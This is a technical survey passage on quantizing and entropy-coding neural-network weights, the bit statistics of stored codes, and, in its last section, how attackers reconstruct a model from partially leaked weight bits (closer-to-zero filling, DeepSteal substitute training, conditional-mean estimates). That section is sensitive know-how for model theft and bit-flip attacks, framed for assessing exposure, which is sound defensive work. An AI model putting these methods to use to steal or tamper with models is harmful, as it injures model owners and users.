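| SF4 | 63.1 | 69.1 | 69.5 |

The ranking is what one would expect from heavy-tailed weights. However, the experiment also changed the format of the activations, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weights. The uniform baseline is also weak, since Banner and colleagues reached 67.4% on ResNet-18 with uniform 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations and corrected means.

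### Learned levels and floating-point grids

Instead of assuming a distribution, an engineer can learn the levels from the weights. Elhoushi and Johnson (2025), in *any4*, give each row of a weight matrix its own table of 16 values. They first scale the weights in groups of 128, then run a version of Lloyd-Max in which some weights count more than others:

level = Σ αⱼ · E|xⱼ| · uⱼ / Σ αⱼ · E|xⱼ|

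The sums run over the weights currently assigned to the level. uⱼ is a scaled weight, αⱼ is its group's scale and E|xⱼ| is the average magnitude of the input the weight multiplies. The formula therefore favours weights whose errors would change the output most. On the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral language models, any4 was more accurate than uniform, floating-point and NF4 levels.

The tables take little space in a language model. For a row of 4,096 weights, sixteen 16-bit values add 0.0625 bits per weight, which brings the total to 4.3125 bits with the group scales and offsets. Convolutional layers have much shorter rows, so the same table would add 0.44 bits per weight in a channel of 576 weights, and in a depthwise channel of nine weights it would take far more space than the weights. Using one table per layer would avoid this overhead, but Elhoushi and Johnson tested only language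 models.

Floating-point grids are a compromise between free and uniform levels, because their spacing widens with distance from zero in a fixed pattern. Aktukmak and colleagues calculated that 4-bit uniform levels can beat E2M1 on Gaussian weights if both use their best clipping threshold, but that E2M1 loses less when the threshold is wrong. Orr and colleagues found E2M1 consistently better than uniform levels under block scaling. The results are compatible, since block scaling sets the threshold at each block's largest weight, which may not be the best threshold.

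Training experiments support this reading. Llama 3 8B, quantized with Aktukmak and colleagues' iterative method and one scale per weight matrix, averaged 58.2% on eight reasoning tests with E2M1 levels and 54.4% with uniform levels. With one scale per channel, it averaged 59.7% with E2M1 and 60.2% with uniform levels. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had nearly the same test loss with both, 0.0055 for E2M1 and 0.0058 for uniform levels.

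### Where hardware favours uniform levels

A chip can multiply the codes of a uniform quantizer directly as small integers. An NF4 or any4 code is an index into a table, so the chip has to look up the value and multiply in higher precision, which loses the efficiency of integer arithmetic.

Dotzel and colleagues estimated the area of the circuits that multiply and add. An E2M1 unit was 6% larger than a 4-bit integer unit, and one with an extra level in place of E2M1's redundant second zero was 36% larger. These circuits occupy perhaps a tenth of a chip, so the overhead for the whole chip was 0.6% and 3.6%. Moving to 5-bit integers would add 17.7%, mostly for memory.

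Uniform levels suit devices that quantize both weights and activations, as many accelerators for convolutional networks do. A language model that writes text for a single user spends much of its time reading weights from memory, so the table lookup needed for unequal levels adds relatively little time. Storing the weights in fewer bits speeds up such a model even if the arithmetic stays in 16 bits.

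### Short codewords for common codes

On a uniform grid, the codes near zero are much more common than the rest, so a variable-length code can store the weights in fewer bits. If the weights are Gaussian and the step size is one standard deviation, the nine codes from −4 to 4 cover all but about seven weights in a million. A fixed-length format would need four bits per weight for these codes, but a Huffman code, which gives common codes short codewords, needs far fewer on average.

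| Code | Share of weights | Codeword |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.3% | 0 |
| 1 | 24.2% | 10 |
| −1 | 24.2% | 110 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 1110 |
| −2 | 6.1% | 11110 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 111110 |
| −3 | 0.6% | 1111110 |
| 4 | 0.02% | 11111110 |
| −4 | 0.02% | 11111111 |

No codeword is the beginning of another, so a decoder can tell where each one ends. The average length is 2.22 bits. No lossless code that treats the weights independently can do better than the entropy:

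H = −Σ pₖ · log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of weights with code k, and H is 2.10 bits. Arithmetic coding, which encodes many weights together, can get very close to H. The SQNR is 10.8 dB, compared with 9.3 dB for the best 2-bit set of unequal levels.

Entropy coding also removes the need to clip. In the earlier example of a layer with 73,728 weights, a single weight at six standard deviations more than doubled the step size under min-max quantization. With a code built from the layer's counts, that weight gets a codeword of about 16 bits and the step size stays the same.

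When steps are fine, unequally spaced levels lose their advantage under entropy coding, which lets codewords vary in length. Halving the step in some region adds one bit to each weight there and cuts its squared error by three quarters. The error removed per added bit depends only on the current step and is greatest where steps are widest, so a uniform grid gives the lowest error for a given average code length.

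### The gap to Shannon's limit

Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the smallest average number of bits that any method can use at a given error. For independent Gaussian weights with variance σ², stored in R bits each, the smallest possible mean squared error is σ²/4ᴿ. With fixed-length codes, the best set of N = 2ᴿ unequal levels has an error of 2.72σ²/4ᴿ, so it needs ½ log₂ 2.72 = 0.72 more bits per weight to reach the same error as the limit.

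For an entropy-coded uniform grid with a fine step Δ, the entropy of the codes is about:

H = ½ log₂(2πeσ²) − log₂ Δ

The squared error is Δ²/12. Eliminating Δ gives an error of (2πe/12) · σ²/4ᴴ ≈ 1.42σ²/4ᴴ. This is ½ log₂ 1.42 ≈ 0.25 bits from the limit. Variable-length codes help more when tails are heavy, as the same calculation for Laplace weights shows.

| Extra bits per weight above the limit | Gaussian | Laplace |
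|---|---|---|
| Best unequal levels, fixed-length codes | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| Uniform grid, entropy coding | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The gaps approach these values as errors become small, and they are narrower at few bits. At 4 bits, the best unequal levels for a Gaussian are 0.64 bits from the limit.

Orr and colleagues compared the methods on language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families. For a given storage size, a uniform grid with lossless compression consistently changed the models' predictions least, and simple Huffman codes came close to ideal compression. Block scaling and separate storage of the largest weights also did well, but neither helped once compression was in use. Orr and colleagues conclude that both act as variable-length codes, because they use extra bits for the largest weights. Their simulations support this, because block scaling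 beat the best fixed-length levels even on independent random numbers, which have no block structure to exploit.

Variable-length codes are harder to decode because a processor cannot calculate where a given weight is in memory, as it can with fixed-length codes. It must decode everything before that weight or keep an index. Lifar and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell processors have hardware support for decompression, though they did not measure its speed with their own method.

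### Dead zones

Ordinary rounding sends a weight to zero if it is less than half a step away. Because zero has the shortest codeword, it can be worth widening this interval, which is then called a dead zone. Suppose saving one bit justifies an extra squared error of μ, and the codewords for 0 and 1 have lengths ℓ₀ and ℓ₁. The quantizer should choose zero for positive weights below:

x = Δ/2 + μ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) / (2Δ)

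With a step of one standard deviation, this moves the boundary from 0.5 to about 0.58 steps for Laplace weights, but only to 0.54 for Gaussian weights, because fewer of them round to zero.

Isik and colleagues reach a related result for absolute error. If weights follow a Laplace distribution, an ideal compressor with R bits per weight reconstructs a fraction 4⁻ᴿ of them as exactly zero, and the other reconstructed weights also follow a Laplace distribution. They present this as a theoretical reason for pruning. The fraction is 25% at 1 bit per weight but only 0.4% at 4 bits, so the argument applies mainly to extreme compression.

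Tonin and de Queiroz tested dead zones on eight convolutional image classifiers without retraining them. They set weights smaller in magnitude than θ quantization steps to zero, where θ = 0.5 corresponds to ordinary rounding, and looked for the lowest entropy that kept accuracy within about one percentage point of the original.

| Network | Best quantizer | Bits per weight | Size reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
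| CaffeNet | no zero level | 1.8 | 17.5-fold |
| VGG | θ = 0.7 | 2.7 | 12.1-fold |
| GoogLeNet | θ = 0.4 | 3.1 | 10.5-fold |
| SqueezeNet | θ = 0.5 | 4.7 | 6.9-fold |
| ShuffleNet | no zero level | 6.1 | 5.3-fold |
| EfficientNet-Lite4 | θ = 0.7 | 6.5 | 4.9-fold |
| ResNet | θ = 0.7 | 7.7 | 4.1-fold |
| MobileNet | θ = 0.7 | 11.9 | 2.7-fold |

They report an eightfold reduction in one place and a 5.6-fold reduction in another because the two figures are averaged differently. The mean of the eight reduction factors is 8.0, while the mean number of bits per weight is about 5.6, which corresponds to a reduction of slightly less than sixfold. Neither figure is a good predictor of the reduction for a single unknown network, since the factors range from 2.7 to 17.5. The sizes are entropy estimates, not measured file sizes.

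The evidence for dead zones is modest. A widened dead zone was best for four of the eight networks, but the zone's width made little difference for most of them. MobileNet was the exception, but it needed almost 12 bits per weight, more than an ordinary 8-bit format. Tonin and de Queiroz used the same grid from −1 to 1 for every layer, which probably hurt networks whose layers differ in the spread of their weights.

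### Lossless coding of floating-point weights

Entropy coding can also shrink a model without changing any weight. Many language models use BF16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Weights with a bell-shaped distribution use few of the 256 possible exponents. For Gaussian weights whose standard deviation is a power of two, the three most common exponents cover 76% of the weights, and the exponent's entropy is only about 2.5 bits.

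The sign and fraction are almost incompressible, so with 2.5 bits for the exponent, the total should be about 1 + 7 + 2.5 = 10.5 bits per weight, a saving of about a third. Lifar and colleagues give the same figure for the Llama-3 family. DFloat11 (2025), which Orr and colleagues cite, uses Huffman codes to reduce language models to about 70% of their size, close to this estimate. Huff-LLM (2025) is another lossless method for language models.

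The saving is smaller for 32-bit weights because 23 of their bits are fraction bits. By the same calculation, a Gaussian layer would shrink from 32 to about 26.5 bits per weight. Counting how often each exact 32-bit value occurs gives a misleadingly low entropy. Tonin and de Queiroz obtained 20.2 bits for SqueezeNet this way, but nearly all of the network's roughly 1.2 million weights have distinct values, so the result is about log₂ of the number of weights and doesn't measure how compressible they are.

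### Rotating weights before quantization

A rotation can remove heavy tails from the weights without changing the layer's output. For an orthogonal matrix Q, whose transpose Qᵀ is its inverse:

Wx = (WQ)(Qᵀx)

The engineer multiplies the weight matrix W by an orthogonal matrix Q, quantizes the product WQ, and applies Qᵀ to the inputs to cancel Q. Q is often an n × n Hadamard matrix, scaled so that every entry is ±1/√n. Each new weight is then a sum of n old weights with varying signs, divided by √n, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian. If the old weights are independent, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) shrinks by a factor of n, so mixing 64 Laplace weights lowers the kurtosis from 6 to 3.05. An outlier of 20 standard deviations in a row of 4,096 weights shifts each new weight in that row by only 0.31 standard deviations.

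For fixed-length codes, the cube-root formula shows that rotating Laplace weights into Gaussian ones lowers the error from 4.5σ²/N² to 2.72σ²/N², which saves 0.36 bits per weight. With entropy coding, the same rotation adds about 0.1 bits per weight, because a Gaussian has higher entropy than a Laplace distribution of equal variance. Orr and colleagues likewise found that random rotations in language models improved fixed-length codes but did not bring them level with variable-length ones.

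Rotation is harder to use in convolutional networks. In transformers, the usual architecture for language models, some rotations can be merged into neighbouring matrices in advance. A typical convolutional network has a step between layers that replaces negative activations with zero, and a rotation can't be moved across that step, so the device would have to apply Qᵀ every time it ran the network.

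### WaterSIC's theory and measurements

The 0.25-bit gap applies when errors in all weights matter equally, which is rarely the case with real inputs. Lifar and colleagues designed WaterSIC to keep the same gap when inputs are correlated or differ in size. It rounds weights much as GPTQ does and then entropy-codes the integers. Its main innovation is varying the step size between input columns.

The theory writes the covariance of the inputs as Σ = LLᵀ, where L is a lower triangular matrix with diagonal entries ℓᵢ. The square of ℓᵢ is the part of input i's variance that the inputs before it can't predict. After compensation, a column with step size αᵢ contributes (αᵢℓᵢ)²/12 to the output error. GPTQ uses equal steps, and Lifar and colleagues prove that its gap to the limit, even with entropy coding, is:

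0.25 + ½ log₂(arithmetic mean of ℓᵢ² / geometric mean of ℓᵢ²)

The second term has no upper bound. If half of the ℓᵢ² are 1 and half are 1/16, their arithmetic mean is 0.53, their geometric mean is 0.25, and the total gap is 0.80 bits. WaterSIC sets αᵢ proportional to 1/ℓᵢ so that every column contributes the same error. This removes the second term and leaves a gap of 0.25 bits for any input covariance. Rotating the inputs doesn't change this gap. The proof assumes independent Gaussian weights, many rows and very small errors, so it doesn't guarantee the same gap at 1 or 2 bits.

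Lifar and colleagues measured perplexity on Qwen3-8B, using WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Lower values are better, and the unquantized model scores 9.73.

| Method | 2.125 bits | 3.125 bits | 4.125 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to nearest | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 16.30 | 10.30 |
| Rounding with entropy coding | 593 | 10.75 | 9.90 |
| GPTQ | 57.51 | 12.77 | 10.10 |
| GPTQ with entropy coding | 13.97 | 10.34 | 9.81 |
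| WaterSIC | 11.37 | 10.03 | 9.79 |
| WaterSIC with fine-tuning | 10.18 | 9.73 | 9.67 |

Entropy coding accounts for much of the improvement. At 3.125 bits, plain rounding with entropy coding beats GPTQ without it. WaterSIC's own advantage is clear at 2 bits but almost gone at 4. On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the advantage remains at about 4 bits, where WaterSIC scored 9.92 and entropy-coded GPTQ 10.66, compared with 9.76 for the unquantized model.

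Some of that advantage comes from corrections other than the unequal steps. WaterSIC also corrects for errors from earlier layers and rescales rows and columns after rounding. One correction shrinks the reconstructed values slightly, because the bell shape puts more of the weights in each interval on the side nearer zero. This is the Lloyd-Max condition again, with one shrinkage factor for each column instead of a separate mean for each level.

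Lifar and colleagues tuned the scales on the training part of WikiText-2 and tested on the same collection. The fine-tuned model probably adapted to that kind of text, so its score of 9.67 isn't evidence that quantization improved Qwen3-8B. The bit counts for the entropy-coded methods are entropies, but standard compression programs reached the same sizes in a separate check.

WaterSIC has no published results for convolutional networks. Its theory should carry over, since a convolution is a matrix multiplication at each window position and neighbouring pixels make its inputs strongly correlated. But WaterSIC stores a 16-bit factor for every row and column. In a layer with 128 channels of 576 weights, these factors would add about 0.15 bits per weight, more than half of the theoretical gap to Shannon's limit.

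## Working out what the stored bits of typical weights look like

If codes near zero are common enough to justify short codewords, some of the bits in a fixed-length code must be predictable from the others. Which bits are predictable depends on the number of codes per standard deviation and on how the format represents negative numbers.

### Bit probabilities in an 8-bit layer

Suppose a layer has Gaussian weights and its largest weight lies six standard deviations from zero. Min-max quantization gives that weight the code 127, so one standard deviation spans σ = 127/6 ≈ 21.2 codes. A weight gets the code k if it lies within half a step of k, which has the probability:

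P(k) = Φ((k + ½)/σ) − Φ((k − ½)/σ)

The probability that a given bit is 1 is the sum of P(k) over all codes k with a 1 in that position. The sign bit is 1 for negative codes, which make up 49.1% of the weights. This is slightly below 50% because code 0 has a sign bit of 0.

The next bit represents 64. It is 0 for codes from 0 to 63 and 1 for codes from −64 to −1, so it matches the sign bit from −64 to 63. This range extends about three standard deviations each way and contains 99.7% of the weights. The bit for 32 matches the sign bit between −32 and 31, and again in two sparsely filled bands farther out. The table shows how often each bit matches the sign bit, with a Laplace layer of the same standard deviation and largest weight for comparison.

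| Bit represents | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| 16 | 66.0% | 74.4% |
| 8 | 57.6% | 63.0% |
| 4 | 53.8% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 51.9% | 53.3% |
| 1 | 50.9% | 51.6% |

The Laplace distribution's heavier tail puts more codes beyond 64, but its sharper peak makes the lower bits slightly more predictable.

This redundancy appears only when one compares bits within the same weight, not when one counts ones and zeros at each position. In the Gaussian layer, the bit for 64 is 1 in 49% of the weights, like the sign bit it copies, and 50.3% of all bits are zero. Published counts are similar. *A Bit Level Weight Reordering Strategy Based on Column Similarity* (2025) reports that around 50% of weight bits are 0 in two's complement, and *Encoding Weights of Irregular Sparsity for Fixed-to-Fixed Model Compression* (2021) found similar numbers of zeros and ones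 at most positions of an 8-bit ResNet-50.

### Entropy and guessing

The entropy of the Gaussian codes is about log₂(4.13σ), or 6.45 bits per weight. For the Laplace codes it is log₂(3.84σ), or 6.35 bits. In the Gaussian case, the top four bits together carry 2.48 bits of information, and the bottom four carry 3.97.

With an entropy of 6.45 bits, a weight is about as uncertain as a choice among 87 equally likely codes instead of 256. The best single guess, code 0, is right for 1.9% of the weights, compared with 0.4% for a random byte. In a layer of 73,728 weights, someone who knows only the distribution still lacks about 476,000 of the 590,000 stored bits. Knowing the sign bit helps much more, because all three bits below it match it in 55% of the weights. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2024) uses this pattern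 to fill in bits that an attacker has failed to read. The sign bit itself is practically impossible to guess from the distribution.

The entropy depends more on how far the largest weight lies from zero than on whether the distribution is Gaussian or Laplace. If the largest weight lies twice as many standard deviations from zero, σ halves and the entropy falls by one bit. In a layer of 73,728 weights, the largest would typically lie about 4.35 standard deviations from zero if the weights were Gaussian, giving an entropy of 6.9 bits, and about 7.9 if they followed a Laplace distribution, giving 5.9 bits.

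### Measured 8-bit codes

Guan, Ning and colleagues (2019), in *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN*, counted code magnitudes in nine ImageNet classifiers after 8-bit min-max quantization. Their counts for four of these classifiers appear below alongside the calculated shares.

| | Below 32 | 32 to 63 | 64 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, largest weight at 6σ | 86.3% | 13.4% | 0.27% |
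| Laplace, largest weight at 6σ | 87.8% | 10.8% | 1.4% |
| AlexNet | 95.09% | 4.88% | 0.03% |
| SqueezeNet | 95.16% | 4.62% | 0.22% |
| VGG16 | 97.69% | 2.27% | 0.04% |
| ResNet18 | 99.66% | 0.32% | 0.02% |

The weights of all nine networks are more concentrated than either calculation predicts. In ResNet18, the bit for 32 equals the sign bit in at least 99.66% of the weights, rather than the predicted 87%, probably because the largest weight in most layers is well beyond six standard deviations. A Gaussian with 99.66% of its codes below 32 would have a standard deviation of about 10.8 codes, which puts the largest weight near 12 standard deviations and the entropy near 5.5 bits. But such a Gaussian would have almost no weights at 64 or above, and ResNet18 has over 2,000. The figures also pool all layers, so the biggest layers dominate them, and a small early layer could look quite different.

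With so few codes beyond 64, the second bit is nearly free for other uses, and Guan and colleagues store error-correction data in it.

### Four bits with tight clipping

Clipping removes most of this redundancy. With the best 4-bit step size for Gaussian weights, one standard deviation spans about three codes. The sign bit is 1 in 43% of the weights, because 13% of them round to code 0, whose sign bit is 0. The next three bits match the sign bit in 81%, 63% and 56% of the weights. The codes have an entropy of 3.60 bits, out of a maximum of 4.

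Without clipping, if the largest weight lies at six standard deviations and gets the code 7, the entropy drops to 2.3 bits and the bit below the sign bit equals the sign bit in 99.9% of the weights. The stored bits of a 4-bit model can therefore be more or less predictable than those of an 8-bit model, depending on the clipping threshold.

Measurements on language models show the same contrast. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) computed the entropy of weights in several formats for models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*. Weights in two widely used formats that apply scaling by group, one 8-bit and one 4-bit, took up about 1.1 to 1.3 times their entropy. The calculations above give ratios in the same range, 8/6.45 = 1.24 and 4/3.60 = 1.11.

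For plain 4-bit formats, the ratio reached 6 to 10, which means an entropy of 0.4 to 0.7 bits. A matrix of mostly Gaussian weights would give these values if it had a single step size and its largest weight lay at roughly 21 to 26 standard deviations. Tan and colleagues conclude that lossless compression could in theory shrink models up to tenfold. At a ratio of 10, however, about nine in ten codes would be zero. Rounding would already have discarded most of the information in the weights, so the tenfold saving may apply to a model that no longer works well.

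### Two's complement and sign-magnitude

Sign-magnitude storage, the main alternative to two's complement, uses the top bit for the sign and the other seven for the absolute value of the code. The code −1 becomes 10000001 instead of 11111111, and −8 becomes 10001000 instead of 11111000. Small negative weights therefore no longer start with long runs of ones. *Pyramid Vector Quantization and Bit Level Sparsity in Weights* (2019) identifies these runs as a problem for chips that process weights bit by bit, since −1 and −2 are among the most common codes.

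In the Gaussian layer with σ = 21.2 codes, the sign-magnitude bit for 64 is 0 in 99.7% of weights, the bit for 32 in 87% and the bit for 16 in 65%. Zeros make up 64% of all bits, compared with 50% in two's complement. Converting from two's complement to sign-magnitude loses nothing, because symmetric min-max quantization never uses −128, the only code without a sign-magnitude equivalent.

The entropy stays at 6.45 bits because each code still has exactly one byte. The redundancy is easier to see in sign-magnitude, where the entropies of the eight bit positions sum to 6.51 bits, compared with 8.00 in two's complement. A defender or attacker can therefore treat sign-magnitude bits as independent with almost no loss. They can predict an unread bit by guessing 0 in sign-magnitude or by copying the sign bit in two's complement.

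Chip designers call the share of zero bits bit-level sparsity, and they build processors that skip the zeros. *BitWave* (Shi, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that in 8-bit networks, zero bits were 5.7 to 32.5 times as common as zero weights when the weights were stored in two's complement, and 8.7 to 47.5 times as common in sign-magnitude. Random bytes would give a ratio of 128, since half of their bits are zero but only one byte in 256 is, so these ratios are not remarkably high. The increase from two's complement to sign-magnitude is better evidence that the weights are concentrated near zero.

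Their hardware skips a bit position only if it is zero in every weight of a group. In an early convolutional layer of ResNet18, with groups of four weights, 17% of bit positions were zero throughout the group in two's complement and 59% in sign-magnitude. In this layer 20% of the weights were zero, as expected for a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about two codes. Independent weights drawn from that Gaussian would give 11% in two's complement and 63% in sign-magnitude. The calculation roughly predicts the gain from sign-magnitude but underestimates the two's complement figure, perhaps because neighbouring weights tend to share a sign or because some groups contain only zeros.

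The gain from sign-magnitude storage depends on the weights having a bell-shaped distribution. Shi, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *SparseCol* that the quantized weights of BERT-Base, a language model, are nearly uniform, so even sign-magnitude storage leaves few zero columns. They create more zero columns by changing weights slightly, for example from −3 to −4, which reduces the number of 1 bits in the magnitude from two to one. If the codes were exactly uniform, all eight bits in two's complement would be random, and no format could make them compressible.

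### Bits of 32-bit floating-point weights

In a 32-bit floating-point number, the top exponent bit represents 128, and the stored exponent reaches 128 only for magnitudes of 2 or more. This bit is therefore 0 for every weight of magnitude below 2. The next three exponent bits are all 1 for magnitudes from 2⁻¹⁵, about 0.00003, up to 2. In a Gaussian layer with a standard deviation of 0.02, 99.9% of the exponents begin with 0111. The five most common ones cover 92% of the weights:

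| Exponent bits | Magnitude | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 01111010 | 0.031 to 0.063 | 11.6% |
| 01111001 | 0.016 to 0.031 | 31.6% |
| 01111000 | 0.0078 to 0.016 | 26.1% |
| 01110111 | 0.0039 to 0.0078 | 14.9% |
| 01110110 | 0.0020 to 0.0039 | 7.7% |

Farther down, each exponent is about half as common as the one above it, because the density is almost flat near zero and each exponent's interval is half as wide as the previous one. Doubling all the weights moves every share up one row but leaves the entropy unchanged.

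*LCT* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the exponents of Laplace weights have an entropy of 2.8 bits, compared with 2.5 bits for Gaussian weights. For integer codes, Gaussian weights have the higher entropy. Exponents measure magnitude on a logarithmic scale, and Laplace weights are spread over more powers of two.

The first few fraction bits are 0 more often than 1. In the example layer, the first fraction bit is 1 in 41% of the weights. *EFloat* (2021) gets nearly the same value, 41.5%, by extending Benford's law, by which small leading digits are more common, to binary fractions. The probability rises to 49.9% by the seventh bit. This bias makes the bits only slightly more predictable. For Gaussian weights in BF16, Zhu and colleagues find that the sign and seven fraction bits still carry 7.92 bits of information, out of a possible 8, once the exponent is known. Someone who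 knows only a weight's sign and exponent knows its value to within a factor of two and can hardly narrow it further from the distribution.

### Measured exponents

These calculations match real networks better than the integer ones do, because one extreme weight doesn't change the exponents of the others. The bit counts in *Encoding Weights of Irregular Sparsity for Fixed-to-Fixed Model Compression* show the predicted pattern in a transformer with 32-bit weights, where the second stored bit is mostly 0 and the third to fifth are mostly 1.

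*NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) measured exponent entropies of 2.69 to 3.35 bits in BF16 models. The sign had about 1 bit of entropy, and the seven fraction bits had 6.97 in total. Its compressor uses the skewed distribution of exponents to reduce them to between 2.6 and 2.7 bits each, including overhead, in three convolutional networks (ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-Base and EfficientNet-B3).

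Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024) found in *ZipNN* that 12 exponent values cover almost 99.9% of the weights in language models, as in the Gaussian example. A ResNet needed 17, probably because its layers differ more in width. *ZipNN* suggests that very small exponents are rare because optimizers add a little noise to avoid dividing by zero. They would be rare anyway, because the number of weights halves from each exponent to the next one down.

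These entropies treat weights as independent, so any pattern among neighbouring weights would make guessing easier. Hershcovitch and colleagues found that shuffling a model's parameters before compressing the exponents changed the compression ratio by at most 0.05%. However, their compressor works by finding repeated strings of bytes, so it could miss subtler correlations. Bravo and colleagues found that coding exponents in pairs lowered the measured entropy by 0.007 to 0.235 bits per exponent. Part of this small gain may be an artefact, because entropy estimated from a finite sample tends to fall when symbols are combined.

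Rounding a model after training or converting it from another number format often leaves many fraction bits at zero, so these bits can be far from random. Hershcovitch and colleagues call such models "clean" and include several popular models in this group, such as RoBERTa and Whisper. Lossless compression shrinks some clean models by more than half, compared with about 17% for ordinary 32-bit models. Further training gives the zeroed bits varied values again.

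## Estimating what a partial leak of bits reveals

Someone who has read part of a model's memory can use the distribution of its weights to estimate the rest. Attackers get these partial copies by exploiting electrical interference between memory cells or by measuring a chip's power use. An assessor with the complete model can work out how close the estimates would be to the real weights and whether the resulting copy would be usable.

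### Closer-to-zero reconstruction

Ghavami and colleagues fill in the unread bits so that each weight has the smallest magnitude its known bits allow. They call this closer-to-zero reconstruction and use it to prepare a bit-flip attack on a model they have only partly read. For codes in two's complement there are three cases:

- If the sign bit is 0, every unread bit becomes 0.
- If the sign bit is 1, every unread bit becomes 1, which brings the negative code as close to −1 as possible.
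- If the sign bit is unread, the attacker fills the byte once as a positive code and once as a negative one, then keeps whichever has the smaller magnitude.

Suppose an attacker reads the code 22, stored as 00010110, but misses the bits for 64, 16 and 2. The attacker sees 0?0?01?0 and fills the gaps with zeros, which gives 00000100, or 4. If the sign bit is also missing, the positive candidate is still 4, and the negative candidate, with every gap set to 1, is 11010110, or −42. The attacker keeps 4, which is closer to zero. The table compares this rule with always filling the gaps with 0 and always filling them with 1.

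| True code | Bits read | Closer to zero | All zeros | All ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0?0?01?0 | 4 | 4 | 86 |
| −22 | 1?1?10?0 | −6 | −88 | −6 |
| 22 | ??0?01?0 | 4 | 4 | −42 |

The rule amounts to filling all the gaps with copies of the sign bit if the attacker has it, and otherwise with copies of the highest bit read, because that bit outweighs all the lower bits combined. (The two candidates tie if the highest bit read is a 1 and every bit below it is a known 0.) An unread sign is therefore easy to recover if the attacker has the bit for 64, which nearly always matches the sign in the earlier Gaussian layer. It is harder to recover from lower bits alone.

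Ghavami and colleagues compared the three ways of filling gaps on a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. Closer-to-zero reconstruction got the fewest bits wrong at every recovery rate (the share of the model the attacker has read). At 40% recovery, it was as accurate as all-zeros filling at 90%. All-zeros filling suits positive weights and all-ones filling suits negative ones, so a rule that switches between them should work better than either alone.

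The size of the advantage is harder to explain. In the Gaussian layer, filling the unread bits with zeros gets about half of them wrong, or 5% of all bits at a recovery rate of 90%. Copying the sign into the unread bits below it gets a third of them wrong, so at a recovery rate of 40%, more than 17% of all bits would be wrong even if the attacker knew every sign. Either the weights of this VGG16 lie much closer to zero, or the comparison measured something other than the share of correct bits. Another model may not show the same advantage.

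### Training a substitute with DeepSteal

DeepSteal, a method that Rakin and other researchers published in 2022, uses the leaked bits to guide the training of a substitute network. The known bits limit each weight to a range. If the attacker knows only that an 8-bit code is positive, it lies between 0 and 127, and the midpoint is 63.5. Training then minimizes:

loss = task loss + λ · distance of the weights from their midpoints

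The penalty pulls each weight toward the middle of its range, but the task loss can still move it away if a different value fits the training examples better.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 substitute trained with leaked top bits reached 88.65% accuracy, compared with 72.68% for a substitute that had only the victim's architecture and 93.16% for the victim. The leaked bits closed 78% of the accuracy gap between the architecture-only substitute and the victim.

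DeepSteal also needed labelled training images, though less than a tenth of the victim's training set. Its accuracy therefore shows what an attacker can do with both leaked bits and suitable data. Such data are easy to find for a classifier of everyday objects, but may be very hard to find for one trained on private medical scans.

### Comparing zero, the midpoint and the conditional mean

When the attacker knows only the sign bit of a positive weight, closer-to-zero reconstruction gives an estimate of 0, while DeepSteal's midpoint method gives 63.5. Under a bell-shaped distribution, the estimate that minimizes the squared error is instead the conditional mean, which is the average of all weights consistent with the known bits.

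For a Gaussian weight known only to be positive, the conditional mean is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. The mean squared error of any guess g is:

σ²(1 − 2/π) + (g − 0.80σ)²

With σ = 21 codes, the conditional mean is about 17. Using it as the estimate gives a root-mean-square error of about 13, compared with 21 for guessing 0 and 48 for guessing the midpoint. The midpoint gives the largest error because it lies three standard deviations from zero, where there are hardly any weights.

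The picture changes as the attacker reads more bits from the top down. The table gives root-mean-square errors in codes for positive weights.

| Bits known | Closer to zero | Midpoint | Conditional mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 21.0 | 48.4 | 12.7 |
| Sign, 64 | 20.7 | 19.4 | 12.4 |
| Sign, 64, 32 | 15.0 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Sign, 64, 32, 16 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

Reading the bit for 64 hardly improves the conditional mean, because that bit nearly always matches the sign. It greatly improves the midpoint by ruling out a range that contains almost no weights. With four bits known, the density is nearly flat across the remaining 16 codes, so the midpoint is almost as accurate as the conditional mean. Closer-to-zero reconstruction then has the largest error, because it always picks the end of the range nearest zero.

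The best guess may change if the attacker has a goal other than minimizing squared error. Guessing 0 gives the best chance of getting a code exactly right, although it is correct for only 3.7% of the codes with a sign bit of 0. Guessing the median, about 14, minimizes the average absolute error.

The choice of distribution family has little effect on the error. For Laplace weights with the same standard deviation, the conditional mean and its error are both 15, and guessing 17 instead adds only about 0.1 to the error. The width of the distribution matters more. If the true standard deviation is 10.8 codes, as suggested earlier for ResNet18's concentrated weights, guessing 17 is barely better than guessing 0. Sign bits alone don't reveal the width, so an attacker would have to estimate it from other bits or from similar networks. An assessor can measure the width directly and use the conditional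 mean to estimate the exposure cautiously.

Batch normalization may explain why DeepSteal works with leaked top bits even though the midpoint is such a poor estimate. When only the signs are known, the midpoints are about +64 and −64, which are nearly four times +17 and −17. ResNet-18 normalizes the output of each convolution, which removes any factor common to the whole layer. The signs have a correlation of 0.80 with the true Gaussian weights, whatever scale is used.

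### Models that run on their top bits

Some models are built to run on only part of each weight's code. *MatGPTQ* (Kleinegger, Crnčević and Alistarh, 2026) stores 8-bit codes from which a device can read just the top few bits to save memory. It fills in the missing part with the midpoint, which minimizes the squared error for uniformly distributed codes. Ordinary rounding can produce codes whose top bits alone are a poor approximation, so *MatGPTQ* chooses codes that work well at several lengths. A leak of the top three or four bits would expose a model in this format more than an ordinary one, because those bits already form a working model.

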